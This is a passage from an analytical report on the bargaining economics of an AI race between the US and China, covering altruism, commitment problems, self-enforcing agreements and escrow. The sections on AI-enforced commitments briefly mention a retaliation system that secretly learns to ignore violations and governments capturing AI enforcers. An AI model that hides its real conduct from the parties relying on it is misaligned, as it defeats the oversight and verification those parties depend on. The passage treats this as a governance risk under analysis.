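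The altruism in the simulation is fairly strong, however. Each person's weight on a neighbour is about 0.37, far higher than one would assume between rival powers.

### A tiny weight and a vast prize

Bostrom and colleagues extend their point about a very rich state's first 0.1% of aid to other weakly held values. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a very small quantity. One of their examples is a planner who cares mostly about giving consumers cheap meat and slightly about farm animals. This planner permits factory farming in a poor economy but discourages it once the economy has grown enough. A planner who doesn't care about animals at all never discourages it. They conclude that, in conditions of extreme plenty, minimising the probability that altruism is zero matters more than raising its average level.

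The gift formula partly supports them. The loser's share of the total depends only on α and γ, so the gift grows with the prize. To leave the loser with its current 10 units out of 10,000, a winner with logarithmic utility needs to put a weight of about 0.001 on the loser's utility. If the prize were a million units, a weight of 0.00001 would be enough.

Their claim about zero altruism is true only when the prize is large enough. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the winner will give the loser's welfare a weight of 0.01 and a 10% chance that the weight will be zero. With a prize of 10,000 units, removing the chance of zero adds 0.20 points to the loser's expected utility, while doubling the 0.01 weight to 0.02 adds 0.27. With a prize of a million units, removing the chance of zero adds 0.40 points and doubling the weight still adds 0.27. So a country that expects the smaller prize would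 do slightly better if its rival were likely to be more generous than if its rival were certain to share something.

Their argument applies to values that a limited amount of resources can satisfy, that nobody opposes directly, and that lose out today only because of their cost. Preventing hunger and disease in the losing country fits this description well. Restoring its armed forces or its say in world affairs does not, since the winner may object to either even if it cost nothing.

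The argument also assumes that the winner values additional resources less as it gets richer. Otherwise, the winner might still pay to relieve hardship in the losing country, but the amount would stay the same however large the prize became. Bostrom and colleagues suggest two ways to ensure that some generosity survives: many actors with different values each keep some influence over the future, or at least one extremely powerful actor is generous. Only the first would protect the loser if the winner were indifferent.

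### Other motives for giving, and for not giving

The formula describes concern for how well the other country is doing. Governments and voters may give for other reasons, or their feelings about foreigners may lead them to do the opposite.

Some people enjoy the act of giving, which economists call a warm glow. Suppose the winner's payoff depends on the logarithm of its gift, with a weight of 0.01, and not on the loser's condition. The winner then gives 99 units whatever the loser already has. If the loser kept 1,000 units of its own, a winner concerned with the loser's welfare would give nothing, but a warm-glow giver would still send 99. The loser benefits from being able to count on the gift, but the gift does not grow with the loser's need. A winner might also get most of its satisfaction from a small, well-publicised gift.

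Dislike of inequality can lead a winner either to keep everything or to share equally. Suppose the winner values every unit equally but loses b units of satisfaction for each unit by which it is ahead. Giving away one unit reduces its satisfaction by one but narrows the gap by two, which adds 2b. It therefore keeps everything if b is below a half, and gives until the two countries are equal if b is above a half. Dislike of inequality can also obstruct a treaty, because people who have it usually dislike being behind even more than being ahead. When the United States had an 80% chance of winning, the Nash solution left China with 2,150 units. A Chinese government that found this humiliating might refuse the deal and race, although the deal would leave it far better off.

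A winner may also want foreigners to live as it thinks they should. It might offer schools, medicine and AI systems on condition that the loser adopts its political institutions or religion. If the loser values this help at a tenth of what the same resources would be worth to it without conditions, then 99 units are worth about 10 to it, and the certainty equivalent at even odds falls from 990 to about 313. The effect on bargaining could be even worse, because a government convinced that everyone would flourish under its own system believes that its victory would benefit the rival's people and its defeat would harm them. Such a government may sincerely consider itself altruistic and still be harder to bargain with than a selfish one.

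Spite is a negative α, which means that a country values its rival's losses. At even odds, and if the winner does nothing further to harm the loser, an equal split is worth 1.7 × (1 + α) points more than the race. An α of −0.5 halves this gain, and an α of −1 eliminates it, because each country then dislikes the other's improvement as much as it likes its own. Mild spite is therefore compatible with a treaty. Spite also makes losing more dangerous, because the winner has a reason to take what the loser has left. If the winner reduced the loser to a hundredth of a unit, the race's certainty equivalent would fall from 100 to 10. Both countries would then have more to gain from an agreement, but neither could trust the other to keep it.

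Real governments will have several of these motives at once. A weight of 0.01 is only an illustration, and the strength of each motive between countries has to be estimated from surveys and aid budgets.

### When several countries could help

With three or more countries, concern for the poorest can lead to surprisingly little help. Bourlès, Bramoullé and Perez-Richet (2016), in *Altruism in Networks*, show that each giver reduces its own gift when someone else gives more. There is usually another outcome that all the givers would prefer. A well-known exception is a single giver that supports everybody else. A race with one overwhelming winner fits this exception, because the winner has no other giver to rely on.

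Suppose instead that ten countries finish with 1,000 units each and an eleventh has almost nothing. All ten have logarithmic utility and put a weight of 0.01 on every other country. Each will give only until the poor country has a hundredth as much as the giver, so together they bring it up to about 10 units. One winner with the same weight and all 10,000 units would have given it 99. If the ten could agree to contribute equally, they would all prefer a total of about 91. If they were motivated by a warm glow from giving instead of concern for the poor country's welfare, they would give about 99 in total without any agreement, since no giver would care what the others gave.

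A third country can also help by passing gifts on. In the 2016 model, money travels along the strongest chain of concern. A winner might place no weight on its defeated rival but 0.1 on an ally, and the ally might place 0.1 on the rival. With logarithmic utility, the winner would keep about 9,010 of 10,000 units, the ally would keep about 900 and the rival would receive about 90. In practice, the winner might forbid its ally from passing anything on, which the model doesn't allow for.

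Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) applies the free-rider problem to the distant future. A moral public good is something that many people want to exist for moral reasons, such as an end to poverty abroad, whether or not they benefit from it. In the paper's main example, a million people each own a galaxy. Each values a galaxy spent on a private project a thousand times as much as a galaxy spent on a project that everyone values, and values both linearly. Acting alone, each spends everything on the private project. If they all switch to the shared project, each gives up one galaxy's worth of the private project but gets a million galaxies' worth of the shared one, which makes them a thousand times better off.

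A more detailed version divides $100 trillion among ten billion people, who also have basic needs. The shared project gets nothing if they spend the money separately and $99 trillion if they coordinate. If one person controls all the money, the project again gets nothing, even though that person cares slightly about it. Bostrom and colleagues avoid this outcome by assuming that the winner's other wants have diminishing returns.

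The multiplier in these examples is the number of participants, so the argument is much weaker for governments than for people. Two countries acting together can at most double what each gets for its money. If each valued shared aims linearly at a hundredth of its private ones, joint spending would be worthwhile only with more than a hundred such countries, and each would need a substantial share of the world's wealth for the total to be large enough to matter. Even wide participation might not favour foreigners. Forethought notes that someone who values national benefits 100 times as much as universal ones would rather coordinate with a billion compatriots than with ten billion people worldwide.

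The conclusion that power should be widely shared also fails for some plausible utility functions. Many people today seem to spend a fixed fraction of their income on good causes, however much good a dollar does. Neither coordination nor the distribution of wealth would change their total giving. Other people might want a certain amount for themselves and care about the shared good only after that. A single ruler content with 1,000 units out of 10,000 would then spend 9,000 on the shared good. Ten countries that each wanted 1,000 units would spend nothing on it, unless they cared about it enough to accept less than 1,000 each under a joint agreement. Forethought found no case in which coordination reduced spending on shared goods, but several in which dividing the wealth did.

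Agreements to contribute are hard to design because everyone would rather the others paid. Forethought models a contract that takes effect only if 90% of people sign. With 1,000 people who value a dollar spent on the shared good at 1% of a dollar spent on their private good, it succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value it at 0.001%, it succeeds about once in 100,000 attempts, even though each signatory would get $900 worth of benefit for $1. Requiring every signature removes the temptation to free-ride, but then a single refusal voids the contract. This is more realistic for ten governments than for ten million citizens. Even so, a government could avoid paying by convincing the others that it no longer cared about the shared good, or by actually ceasing to care. Forethought's preferred solution, taxation by a government, is not available between great powers.

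Climate treaties pose the same problem, because each country benefits from the cuts that others make. *Can altruism stabilise international climate agreements?* (van der Pol, Weikard and van Ierland, 2012) models countries that first decide whether to join an agreement and then choose how far to reduce emissions. When all of them are selfish, only a fraction join and most of the possible benefit is lost. The paper then assumes that countries deciding whether to join give some weight to the net benefits of others, either all other countries or only fellow members. A limited degree of altruism is enough to keep all countries in the agreement, and the resulting climate policy is globally efficient.

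The encouraging result comes from a model in which altruism affects the decision to join. If altruism also affected how much each country cut, a country outside the agreement would already be reducing its emissions for the sake of others. Leaving would then do less harm, so an altruistic government would feel less obliged to stay, and the agreement could end up smaller. Similarly, in the AI race, expecting a gift from the winner makes having no treaty seem less bad. Concern limited to fellow members avoids this problem because a country that leaves loses the other members' concern. A treaty that made the United States and China care more about each other as partners might therefore hold together better than one that relied on general goodwill towards foreigners.

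## Why a promise to share may not be kept

Suppose the United States and China sign a treaty to split the 10,000 units equally, and neither cares at all about the other's people. The country that pulls ahead may gain by keeping everything, even if it signed sincerely. Political scientists have studied this problem to explain why wars happen, and economists have studied when people keep promises that no court will enforce.

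### Power that shifts too fast

Fighting destroys things, so there is nearly always a division that both sides would prefer to a war. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why governments may still fail to agree on such a division even when they agree about who would win. In his model, two countries divide something valuable every year, and one country's chance of winning a war is about to rise. Whatever that country promises now, next year it will demand as much as its new strength allows, and its weakened rival will give in because fighting would be worse. The rival foresees this and may attack while its chances are still good to avoid having to accept a worse division later, even if it doesn't expect to be attacked.

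Before 1914, for example, Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans so that Germany and Austria had less reason to fear its growing army. Fearon argues that such a promise was not worth proposing because nobody could have enforced it. He does not think this problem alone caused the First World War.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, works out how large the shift must be. The rising country can credibly offer its rival everything there is to divide this year, plus whatever will remain in later years after it has taken the amount it could then win by force. If the rival would get more by fighting today, no believable promise can stop it. In symbols, bargaining fails when

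δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > W − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)].

Here W is the present value of everything the countries will ever divide, M₁ and M₂ are what the rising country and its rival could each secure by fighting, and δ is how much next year counts compared with this year. The left side measures the shift in power over one year, and the right side measures what the countries save by not fighting.

Suppose that fighting would destroy a fifth of everything and that each year counts 5% less than the one before, so all present and future output is worth 20 years' output. Two evenly matched countries could each get 8 years' output by fighting now. If one country's chance of winning will rise from 50% to 90% within a year, it can credibly promise its rival at most 6.3 years' output, so the rival fights. If the same shift takes four years, the rising country can hand over all output during those years, which raises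 the value of its promise to about 8.3 years' output. Peace is then barely possible, though real governments would dislike the terms.

The severity of the commitment problem in AI depends on how quickly a technical lead would turn into military power. If it took decades, the countries could keep adjusting their payments, but if it took only months, the leading country would have too little time to compensate its rival before the balance of power changed. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's reasoning and concludes that commitment problems add significantly to the risk of a pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence.

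A threatened country can act in time only if it sees the shift coming. Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* summarises a result by Debs and Monteiro. If a country's military investments are fully observable and take time to increase its power, its rival's threat to attack deters it from making them, and the commitment problem never arises. War requires some secrecy or ambiguity about the investments. This result is less reassuring for AI than for weapons, because a country might build powerful AI for its commercial value and gain military power as a by-product.

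### Sharing without a court

People do keep some promises that nobody enforces. A self-enforcing agreement is one that each party keeps at every date because breaking it would cost more than keeping it. Thomas and Worrall (1988), in *Self-Enforcing Wage Contracts*, study a firm that protects a worker from swings in market wages, when either of them can walk away at any time. Kocherlakota (1996), in *Implications of Efficient Risk Sharing without Commitment*, studies two parties whose fortunes vary and who can help each other. In both cases, the agreement survives only if, at every date and for each party,

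value of one's share now + expected value of staying ≥ value of keeping everything one has now + expected value of going it alone.

An earlier version, *Efficient Bilateral Risk Sharing without Commitment* (Kocherlakota 1993), gives an example in which a fair coin decides each period which of two people receives a whole pie that cannot be stored. Utility is the square root of the amount eaten, and each period counts half as much as the one before. Counting the current period and all future ones, sharing equally gives the lucky person an expected utility of 1.41. Eating the whole pie and never sharing again gives 1.5, so the lucky person would do better to break a promise to share equally.

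They can still share partially. If the lucky person always keeps 64% and gives away 36%, neither gains by leaving. They could share equally if the next period counted at least 59% as much as the present one. Kocherlakota proves more generally that sufficiently patient parties end up sharing fully, while less patient ones share only partially. Greater risk aversion also helps because it makes leaving less attractive.

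When a party becomes tempted to leave, the best arrangement improves its terms just enough to keep it in. Thomas and Worrall found this rule for wages, and Ligon, Thomas and Worrall (2002), in *Informal Insurance Arrangements with Limited Commitment*, found it for households that insure each other. The better terms last until the other party becomes tempted to leave, so help is partly a gift and partly a loan. A country that briefly took the lead in AI could therefore keep a larger share after its rival had caught up. Dixit, Grossman and Gul (2000), in *The Dynamics of Political Compromise*, similarly find that a ruling party's share depends partly on whether it has been stronger at some point since it last took power. Ray (2002), in *The Time Structure of Self-Enforcing Agreements*, proves that if only one party can break its word, the terms eventually become as favourable to that party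 as any efficient self-enforcing agreement allows.

Ligon and colleagues tested their model on data from three Indian villages. The model fully explained how households' consumption responded to changes in income, which a model of perfect insurance could not. It explained each household's average consumption less well, since wealthier households consumed less than it predicted.

All these arrangements depend on fortunes changing. Kocherlakota's lucky party shares because it "is sure to be poor again" and will then need help. Suppose one country receives the whole pie every year for as long as it stays ahead, and that next year counts 95% as much as this year. With the same square-root utility, the leader will share equally only if it sees at least a 3.7% chance each year of losing its lead. If it is sure it will always stay ahead, it will share nothing. Ligon and colleagues also note that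 someone who can save on suitable terms may not need a partner's insurance, and a country with most of the world's resources could save a great deal.

### How much risk deters a winner

Under the treaty, the winner has 5,000 units, worth 3.70 points of logarithmic utility. If it breaks the treaty and succeeds, it has 10,000 units, worth 4 points. Suppose that if it fails, it is left with 1 unit, worth 0 points. Breaking the treaty then gives higher expected utility only if 4 × (1 − q) is greater than 3.70, where q is the chance of failure, so a 7.5% chance of failure is enough to deter the winner. With square-root utility, the chance of failure must be about 30% to deter it, and with linear utility about 50%. This choice mirrors the earlier one between taking half and racing.

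A smaller risk can still be enough to make a selfish winner keep a promise if the promised payment is also smaller. The table shows the most that such a winner would hand over to avoid the risk.

| Chance that breaking the treaty fails | Logarithmic utility | Linear utility |
|---|---|---|
| 7.5% | 4,988 | 750 |
| 3% | 2,414 | 300 |
| 1% | 880 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 92 | 10 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

These figures assume that failure is ruinous. If a failed attempt left the winner with 2,500 units, half its treaty share, the chance of failure would have to be 50% to deter it, even with logarithmic utility. Sanctions that were certain to follow would have to destroy more than half of what the winner held, far more than any ordinary trade sanction would.

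A decisive strategic advantage removes the risk of breaking a promise to share, because the loser can no longer retaliate and the winner no longer needs its trade or good opinion. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated meetings might make traders trustworthy, but they don't help here because a dead man cannot punish the one who shot him. A government might also break the treaty before its advantage was decisive, since it only has to believe that the chance of failure is below 7.5%.

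If the winner is selfish, a treaty has to prevent either side from gaining a decisive lead, or ensure that breaking the treaty would harm even a side that has gained one. A winner that cared slightly about the loser would need less deterrence.

### Growing together

Forethought suggests that the two powers could grow in proportion to each other and retaliate against small violations. This would work only if both cared enough about future cooperation, no single violation could be decisive, and each could observe the other's resources and military capabilities. Large data centres are hard to hide, but Forethought worries that a country could secretly acquire the technologies it needs to break away.

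Proportional growth is not safe if attacking first brings a large advantage. In Fearon's model, no division is stable when striking first instead of second raises a country's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of war, measured as a fraction of what is at stake. Countries may therefore want to stay vulnerable to each other, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they limited missile defences. In "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a similar idea proposed by Hendrycks and others in 2025, each side keeps a way of disabling the other's AI systems.

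This approach creates no shared institution that someone could capture, but it leaves dangerous forces in the hands of whoever governs each country. Powell shows that two countries that would stay at peace if each were a unified actor may fight if war helps a ruling faction keep power. He also finds that countries may fight if deterring each other forever costs more than a single attempt to remove the threat.

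An end date would seriously weaken an agreement to share. In the last period neither side has future cooperation to lose, so both may cheat, and if they expect this they have less reason to cooperate in the period before. Ligon and colleagues note that separate penalties for breaking an agreement can stop this unravelling. Without such penalties, the agreement has to be open-ended, and even then it might reach a last period once the countries had claimed all the resources within reach.

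Forethought also considers a treaty that covers only the resources likely to be useful within, say, 20 years, with a promise to renegotiate before it expires. Inspectors would have to check only the current terms, which is easier than checking a permanent plan. But the country that is ahead when talks resume will largely control the new terms, so both sides have reason to race for the lead as the end date approaches.

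Even so, such a treaty can provide a lot of insurance. Suppose the odds are even today, but by the time of the new talks one country will have a 90% chance of winning a race. The Nash bargaining solution would then give that country about 8,850 units and the other about 1,150. A country that doesn't yet know which share it will get values this gamble at about 3,190 units, compared with 5,000 under a permanent equal split and 100 with no deal. The benefit disappears if one country gains a decisive advantage before the talks.

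### Commitments carried out by AI

In Fearon's model, the declining country has a commitment problem of its own. If it could commit to fighting next year rather than accepting larger demands, the rising country would gain no bargaining power and the declining country would have no reason to attack now. People can rarely make such a threat convincing, because carrying it out would also hurt them.

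AI systems might be able to enforce a promise to share. Forethought imagines each country handing control of retaliation to systems that would carry it out even after it had stopped being useful. It compares them to "Dead Hand", the mechanism for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects them to be far less crude and to answer a small violation with a small penalty. A country could also install systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the treaty. To deter a winner with logarithmic utility from keeping the half it had promised to share, these systems would have to be certain to destroy more than half of its holdings, or have at least a 7.5% chance of destroying nearly all of them.

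The rival would have to verify what these systems would do in a situation that had never occurred. Inspecting data centres would not be enough, because the same hardware could run a system that followed its instructions or one that had secretly learned to ignore violations. Whoever could retrain, replace or disconnect the system could capture it, and in most cases that would be the government it was supposed to bind. A government tempted to break the commitment could wait for it to expire if it had an end date, but without one, the system might go on threatening ruin over terms that neither country still wanted.

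In *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, DiGiovanni (2026) describes more flexible commitments that depend on what the other side has committed to. For example, an AI might demand everything if it could prove that its rival would give in, and otherwise accept no less than half. But commitments meant to make a peaceful division credible could also make conflict unavoidable. Two systems might lock in incompatible demands, such as 50% for one and 70% for the other, and then both carry out what they threatened to do if bargaining failed.

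### A joint enforcer or a merger

The two powers could instead build a military together to enforce the treaty. Forethought imagines an impartial force, controlled by AI systems and strong enough to deter either country from breaking it. Both countries would need to inspect its design, weapons and later updates, and its strength would have to grow as quickly as theirs.

An enforcer strong enough to restrain the winner is also worth capturing. Forethought thinks this problem has ruled out a world police force in the past, but that an AI-controlled force could in principle be tamper-proof and easy to verify. Those are demanding requirements, and nobody has tested the technology for this purpose. The end of the force's mandate would be especially dangerous, because whoever controlled the force at that point could gain the decisive advantage that the treaty was meant to prevent.

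Even if the partners could trust a joint system, they would still have to bargain over what it should do. In *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, Torges explains that different designs would favour different developers. He expects agreement to be easier early on, when people cannot tell which design would favour them. He also argues that agreements to make separate AI systems compatible are generally self-enforcing, because leaving them would harm both sides. A promise to hand over half of the gains is not self-enforcing, because the winner benefits directly by breaking it.

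Merged institutions work by ensuring that a party loses something if it leaves. *Limited Commitment Models of the Labor Market* (Thomas and Worrall, 2007) shows that when quitting brings a loss, a contract can offer a party less than its outside option without driving it away. Forethought points to the European Union's early members, which gradually merged functions such as trade policy and competition regulation, partly to make conflict less thinkable. It also cites Goldstein and Salib's 2025 proposal that rival powers develop frontier AI jointly.

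Each partner would need a way to check that the other was not secretly keeping a complete copy of the shared system. The country that hosted the computers or supplied most of the engineers would be best placed to take over. If the countries had agreed on a date to separate, then well before that date both would start rebuilding what they had given up, and the race would resume.

A merger could also transfer some of the sources of power. Fearon notes that a rising country may want to give up part of its new strength to avoid an attack, and compares this to the territorial "compensation" that European powers once allowed their rivals. Powell finds that countries can bargain peacefully over strategic territory when each concession changes the balance of power only slightly, but may fight when one concession changes it suddenly. Sharing AI capacity gradually, if technically possible, would therefore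 be safer than handing over one critical system.

### Assets pledged in advance

A more familiar solution is escrow, in which a third party holds something valuable that a country forfeits if it breaks its promise. In *Dynamic Risk Sharing with Escrow*, Karaivanov (2026) models an insurer that can hold back part of a person's guaranteed income before anyone knows how much more that person will earn. Holding back any amount makes leaving the arrangement less attractive, and holding back enough makes full insurance possible.

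Escrow does not help, however, if the insurer cannot see what people earn. Someone with a high income can claim to have a low one, and the fixed deposit does not change the temptation to lie. A country that hid its AI lead could similarly deny that it owed anything. The countries would therefore need to agree on a visible sign that one of them had won.

A country can also pledge only what it is certain to have beforehand. Each country in the example has 10 units today, so the winner would rather forfeit all of them than pay 5,000. Forethought points out that contracts between individuals have the same problem, because escrow cannot hold wealth that does not exist yet.

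A small pledge could still help the loser considerably. If the winner forfeits 1 unit and the loser ends up with 2 units instead of 1, a country with logarithmic utility would value the race at even odds at about 141 units, up from 100. If the winner forfeits 5, the value rises to about 245. That is far below 5,000, but the payment does not depend on the winner's honesty after the race.

If countries back a promise to share by placing assets with a custodian, the arrangement depends on that custodian. A bank or neutral government could favour one side, and a country with a decisive advantage might take the assets back by force. The custodian would also have to hold them until the race was over. If it returned them on a fixed date, a country that was ahead could wait until then before claiming victory.

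Forethought suggests combining several of these mechanisms. It is unsure whether they would work, but is more hopeful than not. Combining mechanisms helps most when they fail for different reasons. Balanced growth and AI-controlled retaliation both depend on detecting a hidden breakthrough, so using them together would add little protection against a country that could hide one.

### Binding people before they are ready

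Making a treaty impossible to break also makes its mistakes harder to correct. Forethought compares the signatories to children, whom most societies do not allow to marry or take on debt because they may not understand what they are giving up. A wiser person might realise that a bet was a bad one even before anyone knew the result, which is different from regretting it after losing. When the bet is a treaty between countries, the people who live with the consequences may not have been alive when their government signed.

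If governments wait until they are wiser to make a deal, they may lose the chance. One government may then decide everyone's future, with no rival system to compare with its own. Sharing power between two governments would leave more room to discover and correct mistakes, so the need for reflection is not clearly a reason to reject a treaty that settles who owns what but not how they must use it.

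Forethought proposes several safeguards, mainly for deals between individuals. People might have to pass a test showing that they understand the stakes. Courts could cancel a deal that was unwise given what its parties could have known at the time, or the parties could agree to let a future AI model decide whether the deal was unwise. Society could also cap the fraction of future resources that anyone may commit, or forbid harmful uses of the resources people gain.

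The test is hard to apply to governments because nobody has the authority to set it. The right to cancel creates a worse problem, since the winner would have a strong incentive to claim that the treaty had been a mistake. A cancellation clause would therefore need a judge that the winner could not influence, which would raise the same difficulties as a joint enforcer.

A cap fits this bargain much better. Suppose each country may promise only 10% of what it wins, so the winner keeps 9,000 units and the loser gets 1,000. A country with logarithmic utility and even odds of winning would value this treaty as much as a certain 3,000 units, compared with 5,000 for equal shares and 100 for the race. The treaty would also be easier to enforce, because a 1.1% chance of ruin would deter the winner from keeping the loser's share.

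## How altruism changes promises over time

Deterrence works on a selfish winner because a failed attempt to break the treaty leaves it with almost nothing. But a rival that cared even slightly about the cheat's people would send them a gift, and a cheat that expects this gift has less to fear. Altruism also makes cheating less attractive in the first place, so it can either strengthen or weaken a promise.

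### Less tempted, less feared

Economists first studied this conflict in families. Bernheim and Stark (1988), in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered*, criticised the view that altruism always improves a group's dealings. They argued that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they may be extremely reluctant to punish a betrayal. Others come to see the altruist as a "softy" and stop taking his threats seriously.

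*Socially Optimal Altruism in a Game of Sequential Punishment* (Povey, 2020) separates the effects with a story about a desert island. People sit in adjoining gardens drinking beer. One by one they finish, and each must either walk to a bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. A thrown bottle lowers the neighbour's welfare by 1 unit, and the walk lowers the drinker's welfare by between 0 and 1 unit. To keep the island clean, the inhabitants can threaten that everyone who finishes later will throw a bottle into the garden of whoever littered.

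Without any threat, an islander who gives neighbours a weight of 0.3 litters only when the effort of the walk exceeds 0.3. At a weight of 0.8, the effort must exceed 0.8, so the islander is much less tempted to litter. But the same islander is as reluctant to throw a bottle at a culprit as to litter, and may do so only if others threaten to punish anyone who holds back. Some punishments also hurt altruists less. If the authorities spend a litterer's fine on the neighbours, an altruistic litterer is partly consoled by their benefit.

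Povey finds that, under fairly mild assumptions, high altruism makes a litter-free island impossible, and that the best level is generally neither very low nor very high. (Someone who valued everyone equally would be an exception, and would never litter, because the walk always costs less than the bottle.)

### A cheat who can expect a gift

This report's own calculation below uses the same race as before, with 10,000 units at stake, logarithmic utility and an altruism weight of 0.01 for each country.

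If both keep the treaty, each has 5,000 units, worth 3.699 points, and enjoys a hundredth of the other's 3.699. The total is 3.736.

If one country breaks the treaty and succeeds, it controls all 10,000 units and gives the loser about 99. It values its remaining 9,901 units at 3.996 points and the loser's 99 at 0.020, for a total of 4.016.

If it breaks the treaty and fails, the victor takes everything and sends it the same gift. Its 99 units are worth 1.996 points and the victor's holdings add 0.040, for a total of 2.036.

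Successful cheating is therefore worth 0.280 points more than keeping the treaty, and failure is 1.980 points worse than success. Cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of failure reaches 0.280 / 1.980, or about 14%. For two selfish countries the figures are 0.301 and 4, which give the earlier threshold of 7.5%. A weight of 0.01 reduces the gain from cheating by only 7% but halves the loss from failure.

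When the weight is 0.2, the gain falls to 0.126 points and the loss from failing falls to 0.559, so the chance of failure has to be about 23%. The table also includes the case where only one country is altruistic.

| Altruism weight | Both altruistic | Only the country tempted to cheat | Only its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.5% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 0.01 | 14.1% | 7.0% | 15.0% |
| 0.2 | 22.6% | 3.4% | 38.7% |

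A country is more likely to keep its promise the more altruistic it is and the less altruistic its rival is. The most fragile treaty is therefore between a selfish government and an altruistic one, because the selfish government keeps all the gains if it succeeds and still receives a gift from the other if it fails.

Altruism does leave the victim of a breach better off. A selfish cheat leaves it with 1 unit, a cheat with an altruism weight of 0.01 leaves it with 99, and one with a weight of 0.2 leaves it with 1,667. Whether this makes up for the weaker promise depends on how risky cheating is. If a breach would fail 5% of the time, neither selfish nor slightly altruistic countries keep the treaty, and the victim is much better off facing an altruist. If it would fail 10% of the time, two selfish countries keep the treaty and have 5,000 units each, while two countries with a weight of 0.01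 would each be willing to break it. The victim of a breach then faces a gamble that it values at only about 157 units.

The countries could announce in advance that cheats will get no gift. If the victor could bind itself to this, the required chance of failure would fall from 14.1% to 7.0%, slightly less than for two selfish countries. The victor would lose only 0.016 points by withholding the gift. But after a decisive victory there would be no future cheating to deter, so a government that still cared about the other country's people would have no reason to accept even that small loss. Anger might give it a reason. If being cheated lowered the weight the victor gives to the other country's people from 0.01 to 0.001, the cheat would get about 10 units and the required chance would be about 9%.

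The result also depends on how quickly additional resources lose value. With square-root utility, and with each side giving the other's welfare a weight of 0.2, the chance of failure needed to deter cheating falls from about 30% to 27%. A victor with this utility would give the cheat less than 4% of the total, so failure is still harsh, while success has become less tempting. Altruism therefore weakens deterrence when the voluntary gift is most generous.

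### Which effect wins

Nakao (2008), in *Can Altruism Hinder Cooperation?*, models two people who repeatedly do each other favours. If either cheats, both permanently return to the favours they would do out of altruism alone. The model's general result is that more altruism makes cooperation harder exactly when it reduces the loss from this breakdown by a larger percentage than it reduces the gain from cheating.

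Altruism can make full cooperation easier or harder to sustain, depending on how the giver's sacrifice grows with the size of a favour. If the sacrifice grows with the square of the size, selfish people in the model must value the next period at least 50% as much as the present one, while people who put a weight of 0.25 on each other's welfare need to value it only 44% as much. If it grows with the fourth power, small favours require almost no sacrifice, and altruism raises the requirement from 25% to 37%. After a breakdown, the altruists would still do favours 63% as large as before, compared with 25% in the squared case, so they have little to fear from one. An AI winner's first gifts resemble these small favours, since they require very little sacrifice from the winner and help the loser a great deal.

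In the fourth-power case, Nakao finds that cooperation is hardest at intermediate levels of altruism. Selfish people can punish each other effectively, and people who care about each other almost as much as themselves have little to fight over. This complicates efforts to build goodwill between rival powers, because goodwill usually grows slowly and would have to pass through those intermediate levels.

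In these models people punish because it is in their interest. Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, assume instead that people punish free riders out of anger. Members of a group contribute effort to a shared project, and each member gives every other member a weight of a + λb. Unconditional altruism is a, the strength of the desire to repay good with good and bad with bad is λ, and b runs from −1 for someone who contributes nothing to 1 for someone who contributes fully. A member escapes punishment by contributing at least ½(1 − a/λ) of full effort, so a more altruistic group tolerates lower contributions.

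Suppose λ is 0.1 and each unit of effort earns its contributor 0.2 units directly. The formulas then give contributions of 40% of full effort when the altruism weight a is 0.02. As a rises to 0.06, contributions fall to 20%, the level selfish people would reach without punishment. Beyond that point altruism raises contributions again, but slowly, and they are still just under 40% when a is 1.

Hwang and Bowles cite an experiment with American students as evidence for the mechanism. A rise of one standard deviation in altruism was associated with a small fall, of 0.13 standard deviations, in spending on punishment. They accept that their result could disappear if people punished in order to change behaviour, or if sympathy for the victims made them angrier with the culprit. A finance ministry probably chooses sanctions with more calculation than angry students do, so the model may describe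 voters better than governments. Hwang and Bowles also observe that more altruism cannot reduce contributions when a group rewards good behaviour instead of punishing bad behaviour. This applies more easily to treaties, so a treaty between countries with some goodwill should rely more on payments that the recipient earns by complying, and less on threats.

### What villagers do

When fortunes keep changing, altruism could also make sharing agreements easier or harder to sustain. In Kocherlakota's coin-flip example, selfish people share the pie equally only if the next period counts at least 59% as much as the present one. If each gives the other a weight of 0.2, this threshold falls to 55%. But if a coin decides each period who gets 10,000 units and who gets 1, and utility is logarithmic, the same weight raises the threshold from 15% to 45%, because the unlucky side would receive a large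 gift even if the agreement collapsed.

Altruism seems to help real households insure each other when they cannot make binding promises. Foster and Rosenzweig (2001), in *Imperfect Commitment, Altruism, And The Family*, added altruism to a model of such households, simulated the pattern of transfers it implied, and tested for that pattern in three data sets that followed households in rural South Asia over time. The inability to commit substantially limited transfers, even between relatives. Altruism eased this limit and so increased what households gained from pooling their incomes.

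A later experiment in Ghana, *Altruism, Insurance, And Costly Solidarity Commitments*, gave randomly chosen households cash every other month for a year, sometimes publicly and sometimes privately. The results contradicted two core predictions of models based only on self-interest, but fit a model that combined limited commitment with altruism and social pressure to share. Cash that neighbours didn't know about may even have helped the poorest more than public cash did, because recipients could choose whom to help.

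Close ties have been less helpful for loans than for insurance. Nakao cites research on Thai groups whose members were liable for each other's debts, where closer ties between borrowers went with more defaults. Nakao also cites a study of a German system of cooperative lending that failed when reformers brought it to Ireland in the 1890s. The study attributed the failure to neighbours' reluctance to penalise each other. Insurance among relatives works largely through giving, which altruists do willingly, while a lending group depends on its members' threats. A treaty that relies on sanctions looks more like the lending group.

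### The gift that discourages saving

A rival's altruism can also change what a country does before the race ends. In *Altruism and Time Consistency*, Lindbeck and Weibull (1988) study two parties who care about each other and act at different times. The party that acts first can leave itself in need. The other would have preferred it to look after itself, but by then helping is the best option left. Lindbeck and Weibull apply this idea to a welfare office and its client, and to organisations whose units overspend because they expect a rescue.

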